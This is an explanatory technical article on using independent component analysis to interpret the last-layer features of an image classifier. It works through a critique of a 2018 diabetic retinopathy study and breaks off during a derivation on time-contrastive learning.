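# Independent component analysis of the last layer of an image classifier

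## Image classifiers and independent component analysis

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as breeds of dog or grades of an eye disease. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in these layers, called weights, are set by training on pictures that people have labelled. The last layer is usually linear. The earlier layers reduce the picture to a list of numbers, and the last layer computes a score for each category as a weighted sum of those numbers.

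Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating unrelated signals that have been mixed together. The usual illustration is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of both voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each person, and ICA recovers the voices from the two recordings even though the weights are unknown. The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) traces the method to the early 1980s and its success to new algorithms in the mid-1990s, well before deep image classifiers existed.

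Some researchers run ICA on the numbers that feed a classifier's last layer. Individually, these numbers rarely have an obvious meaning. The researchers hope that the numbers are mixtures of the features the network uses, and that ICA can separate them, so that one output might measure the amount of bleeding in a retina and another the amount of fatty deposit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists ICA among the alternatives to sparse autoencoders, the small auxiliary networks that take up most of the survey's chapter on extracting features.

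### The classifier and its readout

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides small grids of weights across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches each grid. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's records, and pooling steps between layers shrink the results. The network in *Identification and Visualization of the Underlying Independent Causes* (de la Torre, Valls and colleagues, 2018) reduces a colour retinal image of 640 by 640 pixels, about 1.2 million numbers, to 64 numbers.

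Write $x$ for the image and $f(x)$ for the vector of $m$ numbers that comes out of this first part, the feature extractor. These are the last-layer features, which other authors call penultimate activations. The final linear layer, the readout, turns them into scores:

$$\text{scores} = A\,f(x) + b$$

The matrix $A$ has one row per class and one column per feature, so each row lists how much each feature counts towards one class. The vector $b$ adds a constant to each class's score. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, giving class $c$ the probability $e^{\text{score}_c} / \sum_k e^{\text{score}_k}$. Adding the same number to every score cancels out of this fraction, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

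The readout has a property that motivates the whole business of running ICA here. Take any invertible $m$-by-$m$ matrix $R$. Then

$$A f = (A R^{-1})(R f)$$

so a second network with features $Rf$ and readout $AR^{-1}$ would give every image exactly the same scores as the first. Training may still favour some coordinates over others, through the nonlinear steps in the network or a penalty on large weights. But the predictions alone give no reason to prefer feature 17 to some blend of features 17, 23 and 40. If there is a natural set of axes in feature space, something other than classification accuracy has to pick it out, and ICA's candidate for that something is statistical independence.

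### Latent factors and disentangled representations

In *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) formalize the assumptions behind this hope. Mutually independent latent factors $z$, which are underlying variables that nobody observes directly, generate the image $x$ through a one-to-one function $g$, so that $x = g(z)$. Weighted sums of the same factors, plus noise, determine the labels. Ahuja and colleagues argue that this direction, from factors to labels, suits data in which a person chose each label based on the factors.

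A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates follows one latent factor, up to order and scale. This is a much stronger property than containing the factors. Suppose $z_1$ is the amount of bleeding in an eye, $z_2$ is the amount of fatty deposit, and the network has two features, $f_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $f_2 = z_1 - z_2$. Both factors are linearly readable, meaning that a weighted sum of the features predicts each one, because $z_1 = (f_1 + f_2)/2$ and $z_2 = (f_1 - f_2)/2$. But the representation is not disentangled, because each feature depends on both factors. Someone who labelled $f_1$ "bleeding" would overestimate the bleeding in every eye that has deposits.

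Ahuja and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not guarantee the disentangled version. Their practical remedy is to train the classifier in the usual way, then run linear ICA on the layer before the last. Linear ICA can undo only linear mixing, so training has to leave the factors linearly mixed in that layer. Pixels depend nonlinearly on the factors (moving a lesion slightly changes which pixels it affects), so the feature extractor has to undo all the nonlinear mixing.

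### The mixing model

The ICA literature also uses the letter $x$, for whatever vector someone has observed. The model is

$$x = M s$$

where $s$ is a vector of unobserved sources and $M$ is an unknown mixing matrix. With a classifier, the observed vector is the feature vector and not the image, so the model reads $f = Ms$, once the average of each feature has been subtracted. The aim is to find an unmixing matrix $W$ such that $Wx$ gives back $s$. Each entry of $Wx$ is a component, a weighted sum of the observed variables.

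The basic model, described in the tutorial *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000), assumes that the sources are statistically independent, that at most one of them is Gaussian, and that $M$ is square and invertible, with as many sources as observed variables. The model does not include noise, and it does not require the shape of the sources' distributions to be known.

Physics sometimes makes ICA's assumptions of independent sources and linear mixing plausible. Hyvärinen and Oja describe recordings of the brain's magnetic field from 122 channels, in which the experimenters asked the subject to blink, move his eyes and bite his teeth, and put a digital watch a metre from the sensors. ICA produced separate components for two sets of biting muscles, horizontal eye movements, blinks, the heartbeat and the watch. Magnetic fields add linearly at the sensors, and the watch runs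 independently of the subject's blinks. The experimenters also knew which sources were present, which helped in identifying the components. For the last-layer features of a classifier, no comparable law makes the mixing linear, and nobody has deliberately added a known source to look for among the components.

Even when the model holds exactly, the data do not determine the scale, sign or order of the sources. Doubling a source and halving the matching column of $M$ leaves the observed data unchanged, so by convention every source gets variance one. The variance of a component therefore doesn't indicate its importance. Multiplying a source and its column by $-1$ also leaves the data unchanged, so a component that rises with bleeding and one that falls with it are the same finding. The order is arbitrary, so "component 0" has no priority over "component 2".

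### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

Two variables are independent if the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. Formally, their joint density is the product of the separate densities, $p(y_1, y_2) = p_1(y_1)\,p_2(y_2)$. It follows that

$$E[h_1(y_1)\,h_2(y_2)] = E[h_1(y_1)]\;E[h_2(y_2)]$$

for every pair of functions $h_1$ and $h_2$, where $E$ stands for the average. Zero correlation is this same equation for a single pair, $h_1(y_1) = y_1$ and $h_2(y_2) = y_2$. All the other pairs can fail while that one holds.

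A small example shows how. Let two sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ be fair coin flips, each worth $+1$ or $-1$, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$x_1 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The sources take the four values $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, the corners of a square, with equal probability. The mixtures take the values $(\pm\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\sqrt2)$, the corners of the same square rotated by 45°. One of the two mixtures is always zero, so their product $x_1 x_2$ is always zero and they are uncorrelated. Each mixture has variance one. But the mixtures are not independent, because if $x_1 = \sqrt 2$, then $x_2$ must be $0$. The equation above fails when both functions are squares, since $E[x_1^2 x_2^2] = 0$ while $E[x_1^2]\,E[x_2^2] = 1$.

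Principal component analysis (PCA), the older and more familiar method, finds perpendicular directions in the data, ordered from most variance to least. It uses only the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances. For the rotated coins, this is the identity matrix $I$, so the variance along any direction $w$ of length one is $w^T I w = 1$. Every pair of perpendicular axes is therefore a valid set of principal components, and PCA cannot recover the 45-degree angle.

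PCA also fails to recover the sources when the variances are unequal. Doubling $x_1$ gives a covariance matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal. PCA now returns a definite answer, but it is the axes of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are the mixtures themselves, still 45 degrees away from the sources. *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (Comon, 1994) describes ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to the second order (variances and correlations) and therefore yields perpendicular directions. The columns of a real mixing matrix need not be perpendicular.

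What rescues the coins is the square shape of their distribution, whose corners sit at a visible angle. Gaussian sources have no corners. Two independent Gaussian variables of variance one have the joint density

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotate the cloud by any angle and it is the same cloud, with coordinates that are still independent. Two people could propose different rotations as the true sources, and no amount of data would settle the matter. This is why ICA tolerates at most one Gaussian source. A single one has no other Gaussian to blend with, and the method can still isolate it. With several, Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, ICA recovers all the non-Gaussian sources and returns arbitrary combinations of the Gaussian ones.

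The rule about Gaussians depends on full independence. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies sources that satisfy a weaker condition, pairwise mean independence, under which the value of one source does not shift the average of another but may still affect its spread. This condition is more believable than full independence, but non-Gaussianity is then no longer enough to determine the mixing matrix, and recovering it requires extra conditions on the higher-order statistics of the sources.

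### Looking for non-Gaussian directions

Checking independence directly would mean checking every pair of functions. ICA algorithms instead use the central limit theorem, under which sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution. A mixture of two independent sources is usually closer to Gaussian than either source alone, so the weighted sum of the observed variables that looks least Gaussian should be a single source.

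To do this one needs a number for "looks Gaussian". The simplest is excess kurtosis. For a variable with mean zero and variance one,

$$\text{kurt}(y) = E[y^4] - 3$$

Kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian, positive for spiky distributions with heavy tails and negative for flat ones. A few non-Gaussian distributions also have zero kurtosis, but Hyvärinen and Oja call them very rare. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent and $y = q_1 s_1 + q_2 s_2$, then $\text{kurt}(y) = q_1^4\, \text{kurt}(s_1) + q_2^4\, \text{kurt}(s_2)$.

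A coin flip worth $\pm 1$ has a fourth power of exactly one, so its excess kurtosis is $1 - 3 = -2$, the lowest value any distribution can have. The mixture $x_1$ is zero half the time and $\pm\sqrt2$ otherwise, which makes its average fourth power 2 and its excess kurtosis $-1$. Mixing has moved it halfway to the Gaussian value. For a weighted sum at an angle $\theta$ from the first source, $y = \cos\theta\, s_1 + \sin\theta\, s_2$, the additive rule gives

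$$\text{kurt}(y) = -2(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta) = -2 + \sin^2 2\theta$$

This curve reaches $-2$ only at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which correspond to $s_1$, $s_2$, $-s_1$ and $-s_2$. An analyst who has only $x_1$ and $x_2$ can compute the same curve by rotating the axes and measuring the kurtosis at each angle. The curve reaches its minimum 45 degrees from the starting angle, where the analyst recovers the coins but not their order or signs.

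Comon reaches the same recipe in a more principled way. He defines ICA as the search for the linear transformation that minimises the dependence between components, and he derives his search criteria from mutual information. Mutual information is the sum of the components' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole vector, $I = \sum_i H(y_i) - H(y)$, where the entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable a variable is. Mutual information is zero when the components are independent and positive otherwise, so it detects every kind of dependence, whereas correlation detects only linear dependence.

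Entropy is useful here because, among all variables of a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest. The shortfall of a variable's entropy below that maximum, called negentropy and written $J(y)$, is therefore a measure of non-Gaussianity. Now restrict the search to components that are uncorrelated and have variance one. An invertible linear map changes the entropy of the whole vector only by the logarithm of the map's determinant, and under this restriction the size of the determinant is fixed. So $H(y)$ is a constant. Each $H(y_i)$ is the Gaussian maximum minus $J(y_i)$. Put these together and

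$$I(y_1, \dots, y_n) = C - \sum_i J(y_i)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $W$. Making the components share as little information as possible and making them as non-Gaussian as possible, in total, turn out to be one and the same task. The central limit argument was a heuristic that needed the sources to have identical distributions to be strictly true. This derivation does not.

The formula assumes smooth densities, so it doesn't fit the coins well, but their mutual information is easy to calculate directly.

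| Angle between the trial axes and the sources | Variance along each axis | Excess kurtosis of each component | Mutual information between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −2 | 0 bits |
| 22.5° | 1 | −1.5 | 2 bits |
| 45° | 1 | −1 | 1 bit |

PCA uses only the variance column. Mutual information identifies the right angle, but for the coins it is 2 bits at every angle except the multiples of 45 degrees, so it doesn't show which way to turn from a nearby angle. Kurtosis, by contrast, changes smoothly with the angle. Real features have smoother distributions than coins, but their entropy is hard to estimate from a sample, so practical algorithms maximise a substitute that is easier to compute.

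### FastICA

The most widely used algorithm of this kind is FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja present as follows.

1. Centre the data: subtract the mean of each observed variable.
2. Whiten them, which means applying a linear map after which the variables are uncorrelated and have variance one. The usual way is to decompose the covariance matrix into its eigenvectors $E$ (the principal directions) and eigenvalues $D$ (the variances along them), and to multiply the data by $E D^{-1/2} E^T$. At this point one may also drop the directions with small variance and keep only the leading principal components.
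3. Choose a contrast function $G$, the stand-in for negentropy, and call its derivative $g$.
4. Start from a random weight vector $w$ of length one. With $z$ for the whitened data, replace $w$ by $E[z\,g(w^T z)] - E[g'(w^T z)]\,w$, and rescale the result to length one.
5. To get several components, make the weight vectors perpendicular to one another after every update.
6. Stop when the new $w$ points along the same line as the old one.

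Whitening reduces the unknown mixing matrix to a rotation, possibly with a reflection. A general 64-by-64 matrix has 4,096 free parameters and a rotation has 2,016, which is why Hyvärinen and colleagues say that whitening is "only half ICA". Whitening cannot determine the rotation, because any rotation of white data is also white. ICA still has to find it, just as it had to find the angle that PCA could not find for the coins. According to Hyvärinen and Oja, dropping the low-variance directions in step 2 reduces noise and guards against overfitting. It also sets the maximum number of components in advance, and it ranks directions by variance, which may not reflect how much they matter to the classifier.

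The score to maximise is the squared difference between the average of a contrast function $G$ over the component and its average over a Gaussian of variance one. Taking $G(u) = u^4$ amounts to using kurtosis, which a few extreme observations can dominate. In a sample of a thousand values with variance near one, a single value of 10 adds $10^4 / 1000 = 10$ to the average fourth power, which is 3 for a Gaussian, so the algorithm may choose a direction because of one unusual image. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as $\log\cosh u$ or $-e^{-u^2/2}$.

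The update in step 4 is an approximate form of Newton's method. At the best $w$, the vector $E[z\,g(w^T z)]$ must be parallel to $w$, and Newton's method solves that condition by repeated linear approximation. This would normally require inverting a matrix at each step, but because the data are white, the matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, so dividing by a scalar is enough. The update has no step size to tune. Hyvärinen proved in 1999 that, if the ICA model holds, convergence is at least quadratic, whereas ordinary gradient methods converge only linearly.

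The algorithm converges quickly in the coin example. With the kurtosis contrast, and with $w$ written in terms of the sources as $(q_1, q_2)$, the update is $(-2q_1^3, -2q_2^3)$ before rescaling, so each step cubes the tangent of the angle between $w$ and the nearest source. An initial angle of 30 degrees shrinks to 10.9 degrees, then 0.4, then 0.00002. An initial angle of exactly 45 degrees doesn't change, because its tangent is 1 and the cube of 1 is 1. The observed axes $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie at 45 degrees, so an analyst who started from the first observed variable instead of a random direction would get the mixture back as the answer.

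Step 5 has two common methods. Deflation finds the components one at a time. After each update, it subtracts from the new weight vector its projections onto the weight vectors already found. Symmetric orthogonalisation updates all the weight vectors together and then replaces the matrix $W$ with $(WW^T)^{-1/2}W$, so no component gets priority by being found first.

Once the algorithm has stopped, its output can go straight back into the classifier's formula. If $\bar f$ is the mean feature vector and every component is kept, then $f = \bar f + Ms$ and

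$$A f + b = (AM)\,s + (A\bar f + b)$$

The scores are unchanged. The entry of $AM$ for class $c$ and component $i$ is the change in the class's score when the component rises by one standard deviation. This makes it easy to relate the components to the classes, whatever the components represent.

ICA also produces directions when the data have no independent sources, because a most non-Gaussian direction nearly always exists and the algorithm will generally converge to one. Hyvärinen and Oja state that if the ICA model doesn't hold, the algorithm finds the directions of projection pursuit, an older technique for finding projections of data that show some structure. In their example, the data form clusters, which are separated along the least Gaussian direction but not along the first principal component.

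## The 2018 retinopathy study and its case for separate causes

FastICA returns directions for almost any data, so the reason to trust them has to come from outside the algorithm. De la Torre and colleagues offered one for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina. The first author's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Diabetic Retinopathy Classification and Interpretation Using Deep Learning Techniques* (De la Torre Gallart), describes the same experiment and adds background on the network and the maps.

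### From lesions to features

Ophthalmologists grade retinopathy by the number and types of lesions they see in a photograph of the retina. The network agrees with their grades about as well as they agree with one another, so the 2018 study argues that the network must encode the information they use. The network's scores are weighted sums of the 64 last-layer features. The study concludes that these features must contain the lesion information "in a disentangled form", and that ICA can split it into the separate causes of a diagnosis. A map of each cause would then show a doctor where in the eye it came from.

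The grading scale supports the first step because it defines the grades in terms of lesions. The table gives the defining signs of each grade and the number of photographs of that grade that de la Torre and colleagues had for training, choosing settings (the validation set) and the final test.

| Grade | Defining signs | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No abnormality | 55,796 | 2,150 | 7,363 |
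| 1 | Microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels) only | 5,259 | 209 | 731 |
| 2 | More than grade 1, less than grade 3 | 11,192 | 490 | 1,461 |
| 3 | 20 or more haemorrhages in each quadrant, or beaded veins in at least two quadrants, or prominent abnormal small vessels in at least one | 1,805 | 61 | 220 |
| 4 | Growth of new vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina | 1,598 | 90 | 225 |

For the second step, the thesis puts agreement between expert ophthalmologists at a quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.80. The network reached 0.801 on the test photographs, and 0.844 when a linear classifier combined the features of a patient's two eyes. That is good performance for a small network, but two graders can reach the same kappa from different evidence, so the match doesn't establish that the network uses lesions.

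De la Torre Gallart has more direct evidence from 16 photographs in another collection, Messidor, four from each of grades 0 to 3. He shifted their colours through the whole colour wheel. The network gave the right grade only when the colours were close to the true ones. When they were far off, the score for grade 0 was highest. Changes in saturation made little difference. He concludes that the network uses colour to tell lesions from healthy tissue, as doctors do. That seems likely, but the network might also fail on a green retina simply because the training set contained nothing like it.

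### The network and its training

The photographs come from EyePACS, a public collection that the competition site Kaggle hosted, and they vary in camera, lighting and resolution. De la Torre and colleagues trimmed the dark border from each one and resized it to 640 by 640 pixels.

The network has 17 layers and 391,325 parameters. Its first 14 layers form seven blocks of two. Each of these layers applies a 3-by-3 convolution, rescales the results (batch normalisation) and sets negative values to zero (ReLU). Max pooling after each block keeps the largest value in every 2-by-2 square, which halves the width and height. The seven blocks reduce each side from 640 pixels to 5. A 2-by-2 convolution then gives a 4-by-4 grid with 64 numbers at each position, and averaging over the 16 positions gives the 64 last-layer features.

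The designers chose the width by testing between 32 and 512 features. Using only 32 hurt performance, and using more than 64 did not improve it. De la Torre, Valls and Puig (2017), in *A Deep Learning Interpretable Classifier for Diabetic Retinopathy Disease Grading*, explain that they chose a linear last layer for simplicity and interpretability, and that they "expect the model to disentangle completely the features required for the classification" through training.

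About 74% of the training photographs show healthy eyes. To keep these from dominating training, the team balanced the grades with rotated, mirrored and brightness-adjusted copies. The later ICA used the feature vectors of the whole training set.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

The team used quadratic weighted kappa both to train the network and to evaluate it. Let $O_{ij}$ be the number of photographs that the network puts in grade $i$ and the ophthalmologists put in grade $j$. Let $E_{ij}$ be the number one would expect by chance, if both kept the same totals for each grade but their decisions had no connection. With five grades,

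$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{16}$$

Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The penalty is 1/16 for an error of one grade and 1 for an error of four grades, so calling one grade-4 eye healthy carries the same penalty as sixteen one-grade errors.

Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, but counts of photographs change in jumps. The team therefore replaced the network's chosen grades in the formula with its probabilities and minimised $\log(1-\kappa)$. The usual loss for classifiers, the logarithmic loss, depends only on the probability of the correct class, not on how far off a wrong answer is. In the thesis, networks trained on kappa scored higher on it than those trained with the logarithmic loss. With 512-by-512 images, their validation scores were 0.717 and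 0.681 respectively.

Kappa values are hard to interpret without knowing the mix of grades. On this validation set, if the network's totals for each grade match the doctors', kappa is 1 minus the quotient of the average squared error in grade and about 2.1. A drop of 0.01 in kappa across the 3,000 photographs then means the total squared error has risen by about 63. That could come from 63 correct answers becoming wrong by one grade, or from four grade-4 eyes that the network now calls healthy. The 151 photographs of grades 3 and 4 make up 5% of the set but account for about 45% of the variance in grade, so errors on a few severe eyes can change kappa noticeably.

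### Three components in place of 64 features

The team first ran PCA on the features of the training photographs. Ten principal components explained 99% of the variance, which the team took as a sign that the features were highly redundant.

That figure doesn't match the earlier paper, in which de la Torre and colleagues needed 32 components to explain 98.3% of the variance in what appears to be the same network. The validation scores also differ, at 0.814 in 2017 and 0.800 in the ICA study. De la Torre Gallart includes both pairs of numbers in the thesis, in different chapters, and says that the chapters use the same model. A separate training run could explain both differences, and rescaling the features before PCA could explain the first, but De la Torre Gallart doesn't mention either.

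The team then applied ICA with several values of $n$, the number of components. For each $n$, they computed an $n$-by-64 unmixing matrix $W$, trained a new linear classifier $B$ on the components $s = Wf$ to produce the scores $Bs$, and measured kappa on the validation set. They wanted the smallest $n$ that kept kappa close to the original network's.

They chose $n = 3$ components, which gave a kappa of 0.790 against the original 0.800. They call this almost 99% of the original performance and conclude that ICA extracted all the important elements for the classification. If the right baseline is 0.814, the loss is 0.024 instead of 0.010. They give no kappa for two or four components, so a reader can't see how sharply performance changes around three. They also give no rule for how close the kappa must be to the original.

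The 0.790 also comes from the same validation photographs that the team used to choose $n$, so it could be slightly too high. The team had a test set more than three times as large, with 445 severe eyes instead of 151, and reported the full network's score on it but not the three-component version's. They also give no margin of error for the gap of 0.010, which a few severe eyes could produce or erase, judging by the arithmetic above.

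A plot of the new classifier's weights shows that positive values of all three components push the score towards grade 0, while negative values indicate disease. The team also used t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together, to plot the validation photographs in two dimensions, once from the 64 features and once from the three components. The two plots separate the grades about equally well. In both, grades 0, 2 and 4 form distinct groups, grades 0 and 1 blend together, and grades 3 and 4 overlap but sit in different places.

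### Tracing a component back to the pixels

A component is one number for a whole photograph, so an ophthalmologist can't check it without knowing which parts of the picture it came from. The 2017 paper gives a method for finding them. It starts with the score, a number at the end of the network, and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs that produced it.

The main rule divides the score of a weighted sum among its inputs. Suppose a unit computes $2 \times 3 + (-1) \times 1 + 4 = 9$, where the inputs are 3 and 1, the weights are 2 and $-1$, and 4 is a constant fixed in training. The first input gets 6 of the 9 and the second gets $-1$. The remaining 4 doesn't depend on either input, so it stays with the layer. The same rule applies to batch normalisation, which also multiplies and adds. ReLU passes the score through if the unit was active. Max pooling assigns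 the whole score to the largest input, and average pooling divides it equally among the inputs.

Once a given photograph has determined which ReLU units are active and which values max pooling selects, the rest of the network is a chain of weighted sums. The pixel shares and the leftover constants therefore add up exactly to the score. Keeping these constants separate is the main change from an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which also spreads them over the inputs and doesn't guarantee a unique way of doing so. Apart from the average pooling step, a pixel's share equals its value multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with it. So a pixel with the value zero gets no share, even if the score depends heavily on that pixel being dark.

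The constants still have to be placed on the map. Each one belongs to a position in some layer, which receives its input from a patch of the photograph, its receptive field. The method spreads the constant over that patch in a bell shape, with most of it at the centre.

In one example from the thesis, a grade-4 eye has a score of 73.2 for grade 4. The constants contribute 66.5 of this, or 91%, and the pixel shares, positive and negative together, contribute the other 6.7. De la Torre Gallart observes that the map of constants is much flatter and treats it as a mild shift of each patch, while the pixel shares bring out individual points. Using the pixel shares is a reasonable way to look for small lesions, but the sharp detail in their map comes from a small part of the net score.

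The study maps a component by using its value in place of the class score. Feature $j$ gets the share $W_{ij} f_j$ of component $i$, and the same rules used for the class score then distribute these shares back to the pixels. Because negative values indicate disease, the maps show only points more than two standard deviations on the negative side.

### One component that follows lesions

The study contains coarse maps of all three components for a grade-2 eye and a grade-4 eye, in which each point represents a patch of 61 by 61 pixels. For a grade-3 eye, it contains only a full-detail map of component 2.

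De la Torre and colleagues report that component 2 matches the real lesions almost perfectly, with very few false positives and false negatives. They write that components 0 and 1 "include statistical regularities not directly related with relevant lesions". They conclude that ICA works as a filter that separates lesions from blink artefacts, noise and other regularities in the photographs.

The evidence for this is a doctor's opinion. De la Torre Gallart says that he reached the verdict "after a validation with ophthalmologist", and he thanks Pedro Romero-Aroca, a co-author of the study, and his hospital team for the medical assessments in the thesis. An ophthalmologist is qualified to judge this, but neither text says how many photographs the ophthalmologist looked at or whether the ophthalmologist knew which component each map came from, and neither gives counts of lesions found or missed.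 Measuring the "very low rate" of errors would require photographs with the lesions already outlined.

Even at face value, the verdict weakens the claim in the study's title to have found the "underlying independent causes" of the diagnosis. The results section lists three possible causes, but by the authors' account, two of them are not lesions. The third covers lesions in general, and they don't report that it picks out only one type, such as haemorrhages. The hope was to find one axis for each kind of damage, but the result is closer to a single lesion axis plus two axes that nobody has identified.

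The classifier uses components 0 and 1, so it would also be wrong to dismiss them as discarded noise. The grade-3 eye has the values 0.0174, $-0.0181$ and $-0.0237$ for components 0, 1 and 2, which are comparable because all components have the same variance by convention. In this eye, component 1 points towards disease nearly as strongly as component 2, which follows lesions. Perhaps photographs of sicker eyes differ in some way unrelated to lesions, such as sharpness, and the network has learned to use that difference. Or components 0 and 1 may carry lesion information that is too diffuse to show up on a map. Dropping one component at a time, retraining $B$ and recording the change in kappa would at least show how much the grades depend on each component, but the authors don't report such a test.

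They call the method generally applicable and name cancer detection in mammograms as a test for future work. In the thesis, De la Torre Gallart instead tested the network on 19,230 retinal photographs from the hospital in Reus, near Tarragona. The hospital used four grades, and the network's agreement with its doctors, measured by kappa, was 0.791. After the doctors revised their labels to follow the Messidor standard and he retrained the readout on Messidor photographs, kappa rose to 0.823. This is a useful check on the classifier, but he examined the features there with t-SNE and reports no ICA, so it doesn't show whether the same three components would appear in new patients. Romero-Aroca, Verges-Puig and colleagues (2019) also studied retinopathy in *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

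### What follows from a linear readout

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from a linear output to disentangled features. De la Torre and colleagues say that by making the output a linear combination of the features they are "forcing the model to disentangle the important features". A linear readout can't force that, because mixing the features $f$ with an invertible matrix $R$ and replacing the readout $A$ with $AR^{-1}$, which is also linear, gives the same scores.

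In the earlier two-factor example, an eye has bleeding $z_1$ and fatty deposit $z_2$. If the right score for severe disease is $2z_1 + z_2$, a network whose features are $z_1$ and $z_2$ needs the weights 2 and 1, while one whose features are the mixtures $f_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $f_2 = z_1 - z_2$ needs 1.5 and 0.5. For an eye with $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 1$, the first network computes $6 + 1 = 7$ and the second computes $1.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 7$. Their scores match for every other eye too, so the first network, which is disentangled, has no advantage in kappa or training loss.

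In the retinopathy network, there may be especially little reason for training to produce $f$ rather than $Rf$. The diagram in the thesis shows no ReLU between the last convolution and the features. If there is none, everything from that convolution to the scores is linear, and training could have reached $Rf$ instead by finding different weights for the convolution and the readout.

Part of the problem is that the study's conclusions define "disentangled" as "expressed in a linear way", which is the weaker property of being linearly readable. A linear readout that grades retinopathy well supports something like this property, but a separate map for each cause requires the stronger one, in which the causes are separated from one another.

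The 2018 study has a fair answer, since it never claims that the 64 raw features are the causes. It allows that the useful components may be linear combinations of the features, and it uses ICA to find the right combinations. It does so "under the supposition that the feature extraction phase" has completely disentangled the information. Read charitably, the linear readout is meant to put the lesion information into a form that ICA can unmix, and statistical independence then selects the axes. The objection about $R$ doesn't defeat this version of the argument, because ICA uses the shape of the distribution, which the readout ignores.

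The kappa of 0.790 supports the choice of the three-dimensional space, but it is not evidence for ICA's choice of axes within that space. The classifier $B$ was retrained on the components, and $Bs = (BR^{-1})(Rs)$ holds for any invertible 3-by-3 matrix $R$, so any other three axes spanning the same space would have allowed exactly the same scores. The study's only evidence for the axes is the maps and the ophthalmologist's opinion of them.

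There is a second gap, which no choice of axes can close. The scores are linear in the features, but they are scores for grades, so the network doesn't have to represent each type of lesion separately in the last layer. Suppose that the earlier layers had reduced everything to one severity number $s$ between 0 and 4, and that the readout gave grade $c$ the score $cs - c^2/2$. This is linear in $s$, and the highest score always goes to the grade nearest to $s$ (subtracting $s^2/2$ from every score turns it into $-(s-c)^2/2$). Such a network could grade as well as an ophthalmologist even though its last layer contained no information about whether the damage was bleeding or deposits. This kind of merging is especially natural for grade 3, because any one of three different signs is enough for that grade. If a nonlinear step merges the signs before the last layer, linear ICA can't recover them.

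The study's answer therefore requires that the last-layer features be, or at least contain, an invertible linear mixture of the separate lesion amounts. Accurate grades from a linear readout don't establish this, though by some theorems it follows from how the network was trained, given assumptions about how the images and labels arose.

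## The view that training recovers the factors up to a linear mixture

The best theoretical case for the method comes from the theorems that derive a linear mixture from training. In all of them, a perfectly trained classifier undoes the nonlinear part of image formation, which leaves a linear mixture of the factors in its last layer. Linear ICA then separates the mixture.

### Why independence cannot undo a nonlinear mixture

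Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that the simpler method of leaving out the classifier and searching directly for a nonlinear function of the image whose outputs are independent cannot work without further information. Independence leaves only the order, scale and sign of the sources undetermined in the linear case, but the nonlinear case has infinitely many solutions, which, in the words of *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021), "have no trivial relation with each other".

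Wrong solutions are easy to construct. In the earlier example of an eye with bleeding $z_1$ and fatty deposit $z_2$, suppose an analyst observes $f_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $f_2 = z_1 - z_2$. Let $y_1$ be the eye's percentile on $f_1$ among all eyes, and let $y_2$ be its percentile on $f_2$ among eyes with the same $f_1$. Whatever the value of $y_1$, every value of $y_2$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the two are independent. But $y_1$ ranks eyes by total damage rather than by bleeding or deposit alone. Starting with $f_2$ gives a different pair of independent outputs.

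The analyst can construct many more solutions by stretching $y_1$ and $y_2$ until each is Gaussian with the same variance, then rotating every point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The rotation leaves the joint Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the new coordinates are also independent. Each rule for choosing the angle gives another solution.

One way to make the factors identifiable is to restrict the mixing, as *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) does with assumptions such as sparsity. The other is to use extra information about each observation, such as a class label.

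### Time-contrastive learning

Two years before the retinopathy study, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) combined a trained classifier with linear ICA in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. They considered a recording whose sources change in character over time. They cut the recording into segments, trained a network to tell which segment each data point came from, and ran linear ICA on the last hidden layer. They proved that this recovers each source up to a transformation of that source alone.

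An example with sources that vary in loudness shows why. Suppose that in segment $t$, source $s_i$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2(t)$. For two segments of equal length, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that a data point came from $t$ and not $t'$:

$$\log\frac{p(t\mid s)}{p(t'\mid s)} = \sum_i \frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2(t')} - \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2(t)}\right)s_i^2 + \text{constant}$$

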